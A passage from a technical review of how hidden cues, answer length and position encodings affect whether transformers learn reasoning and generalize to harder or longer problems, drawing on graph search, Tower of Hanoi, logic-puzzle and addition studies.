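The pair still contains a cue. In the second problem, "friendly" requires "proud", but no fact or rule leads to "proud", so a model can answer by checking one step back from the query, without following the chain from "shiny". The designer could remove this cue by adding rules that lead to "proud" from another unproven adjective, making the false chain as long as the true one. Someone has to think of each cue, and Zhang and colleagues are right that no general procedure finds them all. But the designer only needs to remove the cues that are easier to learn than the reasoning.

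It is also unclear how much of BERT's failure comes from cues. On the deepest label-priority problems, the model trained on rule-priority data scored 41.7 points lower than the one trained on label-priority data. Balancing the number of rules closed 10.8 points of that gap, about a quarter. Other cues may account for the rest, but the two samples could also differ in the kinds of proof they require.

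### Lookahead in graph search

A more direct test is to remove the cues the designer can think of and see whether a model then learns the intended method. Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) did this for graph search in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*. Their graphs are numbered points (vertices) joined by one-way connections (edges), and no path leads back to its starting point. The model receives a shuffled list of edges, a start and a goal, and has to name the next vertex on a path to the goal.

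They measure difficulty by lookahead, which they calculate from the lengths of the paths. If P is the path from start to goal, and S₁, S₂ and so on are the paths that leave the start and share no other vertex with P, the lookahead is

L = min(|P|, max |Sᵢ|)

where the bars denote length in edges. A search that goes |P| steps forward reaches the goal, and a search that goes as far as the longest wrong path has ruled out every alternative. The smaller number is enough to decide the first move. Take this graph, with start 1 and goal 4:

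> 1→2, 2→3, 3→4, 1→5, 5→6, 6→7

The path to the goal, 1→2→3→4, and the wrong path, 1→5→6→7, each have three edges, so L = min(3, 3) = 3. If the generator replaces 6→7 with 4→7, the wrong path ends at 6 and has two edges, so L = min(3, 2) = 2. Both graphs have seven vertices and six edges, and in each, one vertex has two outgoing edges and four have one. The lookahead changes, but these surface statistics stay the same.

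Saparov and colleagues compared three ways of generating graphs:

- The naive distribution connects each new vertex to between one and four randomly chosen earlier ones, then picks a start and a goal at random. Lookahead is usually 1 or 2, and larger values become exponentially rarer.
- The star distribution has several chains of equal length leading out of the start, with the goal at the end of one.
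- The balanced distribution begins with a chain of L edges from start to goal and adds wrong branches that are at least about as long. The generator draws L uniformly, so large values are as common as small ones.

If the balanced graphs contained only these chains, they would still have cues. The start would be the only vertex without an incoming edge, and every other vertex would have exactly one. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start, as well as extra vertices with random connections.

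The model, a small six-layer transformer, trained on 883 million freshly generated examples from one of the distributions, with graphs of up to 41 vertices. After training on naive graphs, it did poorly at larger lookaheads, even those such as 5 that occasionally occurred in its training data. The naive distribution resembles the AND/OR chain in that a large graph rarely requires a long search. Training on star graphs gave reasonable results on balanced graphs but worse ones on naive graphs. Training on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 20 gave near-perfect accuracy on all three distributions.

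These results count against the more pessimistic reading of SimpleLogic, in which learning to reason from data is infeasible because cues always remain. However, the graph task is simpler because it corresponds to logic problems in which every rule has one condition. The goal is also always reachable, so there is no True or False answer that could correlate with the number of rules. The model also saw more than 1,500 times as many examples as Zhang and colleagues generated with either method, which may have mattered as much as the removal of cues.

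Saparov and colleagues also tested easy-to-hard transfer. A model trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads up to 12 also handled lookaheads of 13 and 14, but nothing larger. The architecture was capable of more, since it had learned to handle all lookaheads up to 20 when trained on them.

Their analysis suggests why transfer stopped there. For each vertex, the network stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and each layer merges these sets. On the path 1→2→3→4→5, one layer can extend the set of vertex 1 to 3 by merging it with the set of vertex 2. The same layer can extend the set of vertex 3 to 5, so the next layer can merge these two sets and connect 1 to 5. The distance covered can therefore double with every layer. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove a similar exponential gain for their own search procedure in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. The trained networks, however, often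 merged smaller sets than they could have. Six layers were more than they needed for the training graphs, so nothing in training favored the largest merges. The networks had learned a general method, but only in a form that worked for the distances in their training data.

With the network's size fixed, the share of training runs that learned the task fell almost to zero as graphs grew. Saparov and colleagues then fixed the graph size at 31 vertices and varied the network's size. They found no clear relation between network size and the amount of training needed.

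Letting the model write out its search did not solve this problem either. In one version, the model listed the vertices it visited, going down one branch and backing up at dead ends. In another, it repeatedly chose a visited vertex and named an unexplored neighbor. Writing out the search made the task easier, and networks with three or four layers could learn it, but they still struggled as graphs grew. Larger networks learned the first version from fewer examples but used more computation overall. All of these networks were small for language models, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones, or training that moves gradually from easy to hard, would do better.

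### Star graphs and cues in the answer

Training can reveal parts of the answer even after the cues have been removed from the problem. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrates this with star graphs. Several paths of equal length leave a central start vertex, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The edges are listed in random order, and the model has to write the whole path from start to goal. Because the paths all look alike, the classifier check described in the previous section would find nothing wrong with the problems.

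The cue arises from teacher forcing, the standard way of training a language model. The model predicts each token of the correct answer given all the correct tokens before it. On a star graph, every vertex after the start has at most one outgoing edge, so when the model is given one of these vertices from the correct path, it can find the next by looking up a single edge, without considering the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended signals.

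The lookup works for every vertex except the first one after the start, where the model has to choose a path. With d paths, a guess is right with probability 1/d. A model that has learned only the cheat would still score well if it were tested one vertex at a time with the correct earlier vertices supplied. On a graph with five paths of five vertices each, including the start, it would get the first choice right 20% of the time and the other four vertices right every time, for an average of 84%. If it had to generate the whole path itself, it would reach the goal only 20% of the time.

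Bachmann and Nagarajan found this pattern in small transformers, a pretrained GPT-2 and Mamba, a non-transformer language model. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs until it fitted them perfectly. Accuracy on new graphs of exactly the same shape was about 1/d, so the failure occurs in distribution and is not caused by harder instances. When the researchers started the model on a randomly chosen path, it followed that path to the end almost every time, wherever it led.

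The task is easy to solve backward, because only one path leads back from the goal. Models trained to write the path in reverse did much better, and even small ones solved the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan also replaced the correct earlier vertices with a meaningless placeholder during training. The models then failed to fit even the training data on most graphs, but on some of the easier ones they learned to solve new instances.

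One explanation for why the first choice is hard to learn is that training gives no partial credit. To make that choice, the network has to trace the path back from the goal through several lookups. If any one of them is wrong, the result is no better than a guess, so training gives no sign that the others were right. The rest of the answer could have taught these lookups one at a time, but it no longer does because the model already predicts it with the cheat. According to *The Belief State Transformer* (2024), once a model has perfected the cheat, finding the right path is at least as hard as learning parity, the XOR of a whole string of bits.

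Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the same weakness affects other tasks in which a writer has to plan a later part before an earlier one, such as a story that opens with a conflict and gives the backstory afterward. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes this. He confirms that the original task is unlearnable in his setting, even with nine vertices, but shows that minor changes make it learnable with teacher forcing. These changes include hiding some of the earlier vertices during training, using branching trees instead of simple paths, mixing paths of different lengths, and putting the target partway along a path. Several of them leave the cheat available, so removing it is not essential. According to Frydenlund, they all give the model shorter versions of the same problem to learn from.

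This would also explain why Saparov and colleagues had more success, since their training graphs varied in shape and length. Frydenlund's own methods stop working as the number or length of the paths increases. He argues that much of the difficulty comes from reconstructing a path from a shuffled list of edges rather than from planning, and he warns against treating graph search as a stand-in for search in natural tasks.

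*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the cheat from other difficulties by changing the graph. On star graphs with two paths, accuracy stayed at 50% under ordinary training, regardless of the amount of data. Training the model to predict two tokens ahead raised accuracy to 100% with 500,000 examples. On binary trees, the path branches at every intermediate vertex, so the lookup no longer works. There, ordinary training improved with more data, but predicting several tokens ahead still did better in most settings, so the cheat is only one cause of the failure.

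Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, removed the cheat by asking only for the first vertex on the right path. They trained each model on star graphs of a single depth, meaning the number of vertices on each path after the start. They left out depth 2 because a model can solve those graphs without lookahead, by finding the vertex connected to the goal. A small transformer learned to choose the right path at depth 3 but not at depth 4. The much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached depth 5 after fine-tuning. GPT-5.4, which Xu and colleagues could not fine-tune, reached depth 7 with solved examples in the prompt and written reasoning switched off.

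Large models trained directly on depths 6, 7 or 8 never did better than guessing, yet training on depth 5 produced a method that still worked to some extent at those depths. The supervision gap recovered cannot measure this result, because training on hard data brought no improvement and so the denominator, H − U, is about zero. The depths are generous estimates, because Xu and colleagues count a depth as reached if accuracy is detectably above chance for at least one number of paths, even if the model still gets many of the graphs wrong.

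## Why harder instances also tend to be longer

Adding one vertex to every path of a five-path star graph makes the right first move harder to find, but it also adds five edges to the problem. If the model has to write out the whole path, the answer grows by a vertex too.

As the difficulty parameter increases, the input, the answer and the reasoning trace can each get longer, but they don't always grow together. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on yes/no problems, such as whether a path connects two points in a graph. The answer is one word at every problem size, but the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect with reasoning switched on, but soon fell to chance without it.

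A limit on output length can make a cut-off response look like a reasoning failure. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), GPT-4o scored 98% on logic problems that used XOR but 44% on equally deep problems that used ZENT, an operator invented for the test. The model wrote more about the unfamiliar operator, and a cap of 256 tokens cut off its responses. In the full results, it scored 98% with XOR and 100% with ZENT. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) leaves cut-off runs out of its accuracy figures. This avoids counting them as reasoning errors, but it can overstate a model's accuracy, because the excluded runs are likely to be on harder problems.

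### The length of a Tower of Hanoi solution

The Tower of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks, the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a disk on a smaller one. To move N disks, the solver moves the N − 1 smaller ones out of the way, moves the largest, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so N disks take at least 2^N − 1 moves.

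The table uses an estimate of 10 tokens per move from Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 |
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |

Adding disks to the Tower of Hanoi adds only a few numbers to the description of the stack, and it doesn't make the individual moves much harder. To find which disk to move, a solver can write the move number in binary and count the position of the rightmost 1, starting from the right. Move 12 is 1100 in binary, so it moves the third-smallest disk. As a difficulty parameter, the number of disks therefore mostly controls the length of the answer.

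### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested models that write a long reasoning trace before answering, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. They took 25 samples per model at each puzzle size. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong. The results raise the same question about length, although the study did not test easy-to-hard transfer, because it did not train the models on easy puzzles first.

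Accuracy on the Tower of Hanoi fell to almost zero at around eight disks. The reasoning traces also became shorter near that point, although the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' problem-solving abilities did not generalize beyond a certain complexity.

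Lawsen, who credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the experiments confused reasoning with output length. He cited a replication in which a model stopped partway because the full list of moves would be too long. He also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they wrote one with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although he ran only a few trials.

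The token limit cannot explain the failures at eight disks, because the answer needs only about 2,550 of the 64,000 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges that accuracy fell well before the limit, and he suggests the models cut their answers short. The 15-disk program is weak evidence of reasoning ability. The same few lines of code solve the puzzle with three disks or 15, so the number of disks no longer affects the difficulty, and the program is so common that it was probably in the models' training data.

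In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues reported that with ten disks, the first wrong move typically came within about the first 100 of 1,023 moves, or roughly 1,000 tokens into the answer. They also reran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always writes its most probable next token. This removes errors caused by random token choice, but accuracy still collapsed, and one disk earlier than before.

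*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) shortened the answers instead, asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time and starting each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so the length of a single response was not the whole problem. But a full eight-disk solution takes 255 correct moves. A model that gets 1% of moves wrong will complete only about 8% of such puzzles, however many prompts it uses.

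### Giving up and making mistakes

A model may also stop early because it wrongly expects to run out of room. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, measured how often this happened on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, all of which had solutions short enough for the models to write. A panel of language models read each reasoning trace and looked for statements that the task was too long or exceeded the model's capacity. The share of failures in which the model gave up for this reason varied widely:

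| Model | Failures from giving up |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.3% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 41.6% |
| o4-mini | 19.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.1% |

Shojaee and colleagues studied the traces of the two models at the top most closely. Lawsen's explanation therefore fits those models fairly well, but it would account for few of the failures of Gemini 2.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

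A model that gives up on a puzzle might not have solved it by continuing. Igbinedion and colleagues fine-tuned another model, GPT-OSS-20B, on successful traces that contained no statements about giving up. The training puzzles had even numbers of disks and the test puzzles had odd numbers. With seven disks, the rate of giving up fell from 63% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or one more puzzle out of 30. Most runs that no longer gave up still ended in a wrong answer. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern on the Tower of Hanoi and other puzzles, where longer traces often remained invalid despite large token budgets.

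Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that small errors accumulate to produce these wrong answers. They kept the puzzle at ten disks and asked for only the first c moves, so they could lengthen the answer without changing the puzzle. They also gave the models the binary rule for choosing a disk, and shuffled the disks' labels so that a memorized solution would not work. Accuracy still collapsed as c increased.

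Their explanation is that a transformer gives slightly wrong weights to the tokens it draws on. When many tokens look alike, the errors tend to point the same way and add up, and the model writes a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. In its simplest form, with a second parameter set to 2, their formula is

accuracy = 1 − exp(−1 / (r × c²))

where r is a noise rate that depends on the model and the prompt. If accuracy is 99% at 100 moves, the formula gives 68% at 200 moves, 25% at 400 and 7% at 800. Independent errors at a constant rate would give 98%, 96% and 92%. A sudden collapse is therefore not enough to show that a model has reached a limit on the complexity it can reason about, because gradually accumulating errors can produce one too.

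The formula fitted most of the eight tasks that Raju and Netrapalli tried, but this does not establish the cause, because a version with uncorrelated errors fitted about as well. The original formula also worked for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition only when the prompt made the model follow a fixed method.

The dispute is partly about what counts as reasoning. Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to noise because the model has been told exactly what to do. Shojaee and colleagues count the inability to carry out a known algorithm as a reasoning limitation in itself. A test of transfer to harder problems would ideally measure whether the model can find the method, but under either interpretation a model that can find it could still fail.

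Comparing a five-disk solution with the start of a ten-disk one could also help separate the effect of answer length from that of puzzle size. The first 31 moves of a ten-disk solution involve only the five smallest disks and, apart from the choice of pegs, are the same as a complete five-disk solution. If errors depended only on the number of moves written so far, a model would do equally well on both. Results from Shojaee and colleagues suggest that it might not. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten. The expected length of the whole solution may affect how carefully the model works from the start.

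In River Crossing, another of the four puzzles, a longer answer is not always harder. Pairs of actors and agents have to cross in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. Shojaee and colleagues originally included cases with six or more pairs and a boat for three. Lawsen pointed out that these are impossible, and Shojaee and colleagues later removed them. They noted that models already failed with three pairs, which needs only 11 crossings. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes up to 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The smaller boat leaves far fewer safe moves.

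### Varying length and depth separately

A generator can separate length from reasoning depth with a factorial design, which combines every value of one with every possible value of the other. The researcher can then compare instances of the same length but different depths, and instances of the same depth but different lengths. Boolean expressions suit this design well:

> ((1 AND 0) OR (1 AND 1))
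>
> (((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND 1)

Both expressions contain the same bits, operators and number of brackets, but the first is two operations deep and the second is three.

*Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (He, 2026) used this design to test a small GPT-2 network trained to output the value of an expression directly, without a reasoning trace. The training expressions had at most five operators (AND, OR and NOT), and the test expressions had up to 14. Length is the number of operators, and depth is the number of nested levels. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50%.

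| Depth | 5 operators | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 86 | 70 | 66 | 67 | 80 | 67 | 74 | 70 | – |
| 5 | 98 | 82 | 57 | 56 | 59 | 62 | 68 | 66 | 56 | 68 |
| 6 | – | 64 | 54 | 53 | 61 | 54 | 58 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| 7 | – | – | 48 | 53 | 56 | 51 | 54 | 53 | 52 | 53 |

Accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth when length was fixed, and −0.21 with length when depth was fixed. The paper concludes that depth is a far greater challenge than length.

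The table supports a weaker conclusion. The correlations cover only expressions with six or more operators, so they leave out the drop in accuracy just past the training lengths. At depth 4, which the network had seen in training, accuracy fell from 100% at five operators to 70% at seven. Including the five-operator column changes the correlation with length from −0.31 to about −0.60 at depth 4, and from −0.18 to about −0.50 at depth 5. Each correlation with depth also rests on only three or four values, so a value near −1 is easier to get.

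Correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, but accuracy does not fall in a straight line as length increases. It drops steeply just beyond the training range and then levels off. Beyond five operators, adding more makes little consistent difference, while adding depth continues to lower accuracy until it reaches chance.

This experiment also cannot test new depths at familiar lengths. An expression needs at least six operators to have six nested levels, so every expression deeper than those in training was also longer. A researcher could avoid this by training on long but shallow expressions, for example ones with up to eight operators but no more than four levels. Expressions with eight operators and six levels would then be new only in depth.

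### Why length dominates in CogniLoad

Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2025) reached almost the opposite conclusion in *CogniLoad*, which tested 22 language models on generated puzzles. Each puzzle first describes several people by attributes such as sock color and the music they last listened to. A series of statements then changes these attributes. For example, everyone in green socks might switch to electronic music. The model has to apply the statements in order and then answer a question about one person.

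The generator has three separate settings:

- Length is the number of statements, from 20 to 250.
- Intrinsic difficulty, from 1 to 10, controls the number of people, attributes and possible values, and how many conditions and changes a statement can contain.
- The relevant share is the percentage of statements that change the person in the question. The others act as distractors.

Kaiser and colleagues found that length was the main constraint. As the number of statements rose from 20 to 50, the average accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on DeepSeek's outputs fell from 89% to 66%, and that of Qwen3-8B fell from 71% to 40%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. Intrinsic difficulty also mattered, and 12 of the 22 models scored below 50% when it was set to 5. GPT-5 scored 100% at the lowest difficulty setting and 82% at the highest.

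The two studies' conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because "length" means something different in each. Adding operators to a Boolean expression at a fixed depth adds work that a solver can do in parallel, while adding statements in CogniLoad usually adds steps that have to happen in order. If half of the statements are relevant, going from 20 statements to 250 raises the number of changes to the person the question is about from 10 to 125. CogniLoad's length setting therefore partly measures what this report calls reasoning depth.

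Lengthening a puzzle while keeping the number of relevant changes fixed also adds distractors. For example, a puzzle with 20 statements, half of them relevant, has ten relevant changes, as does a puzzle with 100 statements, a tenth of them relevant. But the longer puzzle has 90 distractors instead of 10, and the model would have to check whether each one applied.

The models also differ. He trained a small network on short expressions, so any longer input was unfamiliar, and made it answer immediately. Kaiser and colleagues prompted large pretrained models that could write out intermediate steps. They limited the input and output together to 32,000 tokens, so a longer puzzle left less room for those steps even though it needed more of it. This limit could explain some of the apparent effect of length.

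Ramezanali, Vazifeh and Santi (2025) varied the length of the solution in *seqBench*, a set of generated mazes with locked doors. The model reads a list of facts about the maze and has to write every action on the way to the goal, including picking up keys. In the main test, each maze had the same overall size and two keys, while the number of actions L varied. The share of mazes solved fell approximately as

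success rate = exp(−L / L₀)

where L₀ is the number of actions at which a model solves about 37% of mazes. It was 85.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. This curve is what independent errors at a constant rate would produce, whereas Raju and Netrapalli found that such errors did not fit their tasks well. Accuracy can therefore decline with length in different ways on different tasks, even for the same family of models.

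Ramezanali and colleagues also added locked doors while keeping the number of actions between 40 and 60. Success rates declined as models had to make more detours to collect keys. Because the solutions stayed about as long, this is better evidence than the main test that a problem's structure can make it harder independently of answer length. However, the traces tended to grow or stay long as detours increased, so one of the three lengths still varied.

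### Padding an easy problem

A researcher can make easy problems long by adding text that doesn't affect the answer, instead of keeping hard ones short. Suppose a model solves 95% of easy problems, 85% of the same problems padded to the length of the hard ones, and 50% of the hard ones. Length alone then accounts for 10 points of the drop, and something else must explain the other 35.

Igbinedion and colleagues cite *Same Task, More Tokens* (Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg, 2024) among studies in which accuracy fell substantially when the context grew longer but the task stayed the same. Researchers therefore cannot assume that longer inputs are harmless, even when they fit easily within a model's context window.

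Ramezanali and colleagues ran a related test by adding irrelevant facts to mazes that took 40 to 60 actions to solve. The success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from over 70% with no irrelevant facts to about 20% with the most. Shuffling the facts had little effect. However, the irrelevant facts resemble the ones the model needs and might lead it down a wrong path, so the drop of about 50 points combines the effects of length and distraction.

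Completely neutral padding can instead lead the researcher to underestimate the effect of length. A model may learn to ignore a repeated filler sentence, while every part of a long, hard problem may matter, so the padded problem would be too easy a comparison.

Padding made from the task's own symbols is a compromise because it gives the model a little more to compute. In the expression (((1 AND 0) OR 1) AND 1), for example, a generator could replace the last 1 with (1 AND 1), which adds an operator without changing the value or the depth. The extra computation can happen in parallel with the rest.

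Padding the input does not equalize the length of the answer or the reasoning trace. A padded three-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle still has a seven-move solution, so it doesn't test how well a model can write out the 255 moves needed for eight disks. Padding can also create a new difficulty for a model trained only on short problems, because it moves the relevant words to positions where they never appeared in training.

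## Positions the model was never trained on

Attention, the step in which a transformer combines information across tokens, ignores their order. For each token, the network scores how relevant every other token is, converts the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses those weights to average the tokens' lists of numbers. Shuffling the tokens would not change the result, so 12 and 21 would look alike. A position encoding adds the missing information about order. Longer instances contain positions, or distances between tokens, that never occurred in training, so a model that can add two digits can still fail because it selects the wrong digits to add.

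### Finding one pair of digits

Many studies write sums with the units first, so that the model computes each carry before using it. For example, 345 + 678 = 1023 becomes 543 + 876 = 3201. The hundreds digit of the answer depends on the two hundreds digits and the carry from the tens, however long the numbers are. But where the model has to look for those digits changes with the length of the numbers. The positions below count each symbol as one token.

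| Digits per number | First hundreds digit | Second hundreds digit | Last token before the answer's hundreds digit | Steps back to the first | Steps back to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 14 | 24 | 21 | 10 |
| 11 | 3 | 15 | 26 | 23 | 11 |
| 40 | 3 | 44 | 84 | 81 | 40 |
| 100 | 3 | 104 | 204 | 201 | 100 |

To add a pair of digits from two n-digit numbers, the model has to look back 2n + 1 steps for one digit and n steps for the other. After training on up to 10 digits, the model finds the hundreds digits of an 11-digit sum at familiar positions, but it has never had to look back 23 steps. If it looks back 22 steps, it picks up the thousands digit instead. After training on up to 40 digits, the model also encounters unfamiliar positions in a 100-digit sum, since the training sums end at about position 123.

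Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, found this kind of error in models trained on 10-digit sums. On 11-digit sums, the models often added neighboring digits instead of the correct ones. Writing each pair of digits side by side did not help, because the models then made the same kind of mistake in the output.

### How encodings behave beyond the training length

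The simplest encoding gives each position its own list of numbers, which the network learns along with its other weights. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, prove that such a network learns nothing about positions past the longest training input. Those positions never enter the calculation during training, so their numbers stay at their random starting values or, with weight decay, shrink toward zero. In one experiment, a one-layer network was trained to copy the second-to-last token of inputs 8 to 16 tokens long. It was perfect at those lengths, but its accuracy fell to about 7% on longer inputs, where guessing gives 5%.

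Relative encodings represent the distance between two tokens instead. The rotary encoding, which most large language models use, rotates each token's numbers by an angle that depends on its position, so that position affects a score only through the distance. In the same experiment, a rotary network still scored 83% at length 48. It gave the most attention to the right token in every run at every length, but the other tokens took a growing share of the total. If L is the number of tokens and r is the average weight of the others relative to the right one, the right token receives

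a = 1 / (1 + (L − 1)r)

This formula, once fitted, gives a share of about 0.87 for 16 tokens and 0.54 for 48. A longer input can therefore weaken a correct lookup even when the rule transfers perfectly.

This copying task favors relative encodings because the token to copy is always the same distance away. When adding numbers, the relevant distance grows with the number of digits. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, isolated the effect of new distances by keeping every input at 256 tokens. They trained models to copy ten tokens after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on shorter and longer delays. Models with a rotary encoding, a fixed penalty for distance, or no position encoding all did well within the trained range and worse outside it. No position was new, so unfamiliar distances are enough to cause failure.

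The rotary encoding did worst in that test, and using no encoding did best. A network can do without a position encoding if each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models. The first token then attends to one token, the second to two, and so on, and the network can learn to work out positions from this.

### Randomized positions

If unfamiliar position values cause the failure, training can include those values without using longer inputs. In *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained on inputs of up to 40 tokens but drew the position numbers at random from 1 to 2,048 and sorted them. A five-token input might have positions 12, 380, 411, 1,006 and 1,950. The tokens stay in order, and training covers the whole range of numbers. They tested on lengths of 41 to 500.

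Ruoss and colleagues trained 6,000 models on 15 generated tasks. Randomizing the position encodings raised accuracy by 12.0 percentage points on average, but results varied widely between tasks. The table compares the best ordinary encoding with the best randomized one. Each score is the best of 30 runs, averaged over the test lengths, and guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Ordinary | Randomized |
|---|---|---|
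| Find the missing symbol in a repeated string | 56.5% | 100.0% |
| Reverse a string | 62.3% | 95.1% |
| Add binary numbers | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Say whether the number of ones is odd (parity) | 51.8% | 52.6% |

The first two rows are good evidence that position values caused much of the failure, because the task and the training lengths stayed the same. Position cannot be the whole problem for parity, which does not depend on the order of the bits. A network without any position encoding still scored only 51.9% on parity.

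Addition improved only a little, possibly because randomizing positions preserves their order but not the distance between them. The matching digit is still n tokens back, but the difference between the two position numbers changes between batches, so the network has to count tokens instead of subtracting positions. The researcher also has to know the maximum test length in advance. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, apply the same idea with fractional position values instead of whole numbers and also report better length generalization.

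### Index hints and FIRE

Index hints label the digits so that the model doesn't have to count. For example, 42 + 39 = 81 becomes a4b2 + a3b9 = a8b1. To write the digit after the b in the answer, the model finds the other two b's and reads the digits that follow them. It searches by content, so it doesn't matter whether the digits are 23 or 201 tokens away.

Zhou and colleagues combined hints with units-first sums, randomized positions and an encoding called FIRE. FIRE passes the following ratio through a small learned function and adds the result to the attention score:

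log(c × distance + 1) / log(c × position + 1)

In this ratio, c is a learned number, and position is where the token looking back sits in the input. For early positions, a learned minimum replaces the position. A token cannot look back past the start of the input, so the ratio stays between 0 and 1 at any length. In long inputs, though, neighboring tokens far back get closer together on this scale.

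The models had 25 million parameters and trained on 30 million sums of up to 40 digits. The best of ten runs solved more than 98% of 100-digit sums, which are 2.5 times the maximum training length. The previous record was 1.5 times the training length. With the other three encodings in the comparison, accuracy declined visibly beyond 60 digits even in the best runs. Without hints, none of the four encodings generalized to longer sums, and two of them had trouble even with 40-digit sums.

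Zhou and colleagues split addition into finding the right digits and adding them with the carry. They consider the second part easier because it has only a limited number of possible inputs. The success of hints supports this view, but hints also change the task by supplying the alignment that the model would otherwise have to find. The remaining errors were about as common with carries as without. But if the test sums had random digits, they would contain few long carry chains, so this result does not rule out trouble with the hardest sums.

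The ten runs used the same data in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. All fitted the training data and solved new sums of familiar lengths, but their accuracy on long sums varied greatly. In a second experiment with three sets of starting weights and five data orders, changing the order alone also made a large difference. The difficulty of the sums was the same in every run, so it cannot explain the variation. A single failed run is therefore poor evidence that a network cannot generalize.

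### Longer inputs without new addresses

In October 2026, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson ran a much broader test than these experiments and found no position encoding that worked for every task. Their paper, *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, checked seven theories of what transformers can do against the results of training them. For length generalization, they trained on problem sizes from 8 to 32 and tested up to 256. They combined nine options for encoding position with three network sizes and ran each of the 27 combinations five times.

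In one task, the input is a list of symbols followed by an address, such as 5, and the model has to name the symbol at that address. If addresses grew with the list, a long test list could come with an address token that the model had never seen. Altabaa and colleagues therefore limited addresses to 0 through 19 at every list size, so the model is never asked about the extra positions in longer lists. Some networks generalized to longer lists under these conditions, using sinusoidal encodings, which give each position a fixed pattern of waves.

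The design still leaves some positions the model was never trained on. The address comes right after the list, so it is the 257th token after a 256-symbol list, but it was never later than the 33rd in training. Because the search starts from the address, a failure could still come from the address's position or its distance to the target.

The best choice of encoding was different for other tasks. Relative encodings worked for finding the previous occurrence of a symbol and reporting what came after it. For tracking brackets nested to any depth, only a network without an encoding reached the largest size, and it did so in just one run out of five. Testing a single encoding could have led to the wrong conclusion about either task.

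The networks' failure on binary addition does not contradict the 100-digit result, because the sums had no index hints and the training set for length generalization had 8,192 examples, compared with 30 million in the earlier study. In separate experiments that trained and tested at the same length, networks learned addition only for small inputs. Accuracy in these experiments varied between runs and improved with more data, so Altabaa and colleagues suspect that the networks can represent the task but have difficulty learning it.

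### Predicting which tasks generalize

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, which introduced index hints, also proposed the RASP-L conjecture for predicting on which tasks a transformer will generalize to longer inputs. RASP-L is a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. The conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize if it can represent the solution at every length, a short RASP-L program can express that solution, and no shorter program fits the training lengths but fails on longer ones.

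A RASP-L program can compare positions or move to the next one, but it cannot do arbitrary arithmetic with them. Looking back 2n + 1 tokens is therefore awkward to express, whereas matching two b's is easy. The conjecture fits the results for addition with and without hints.

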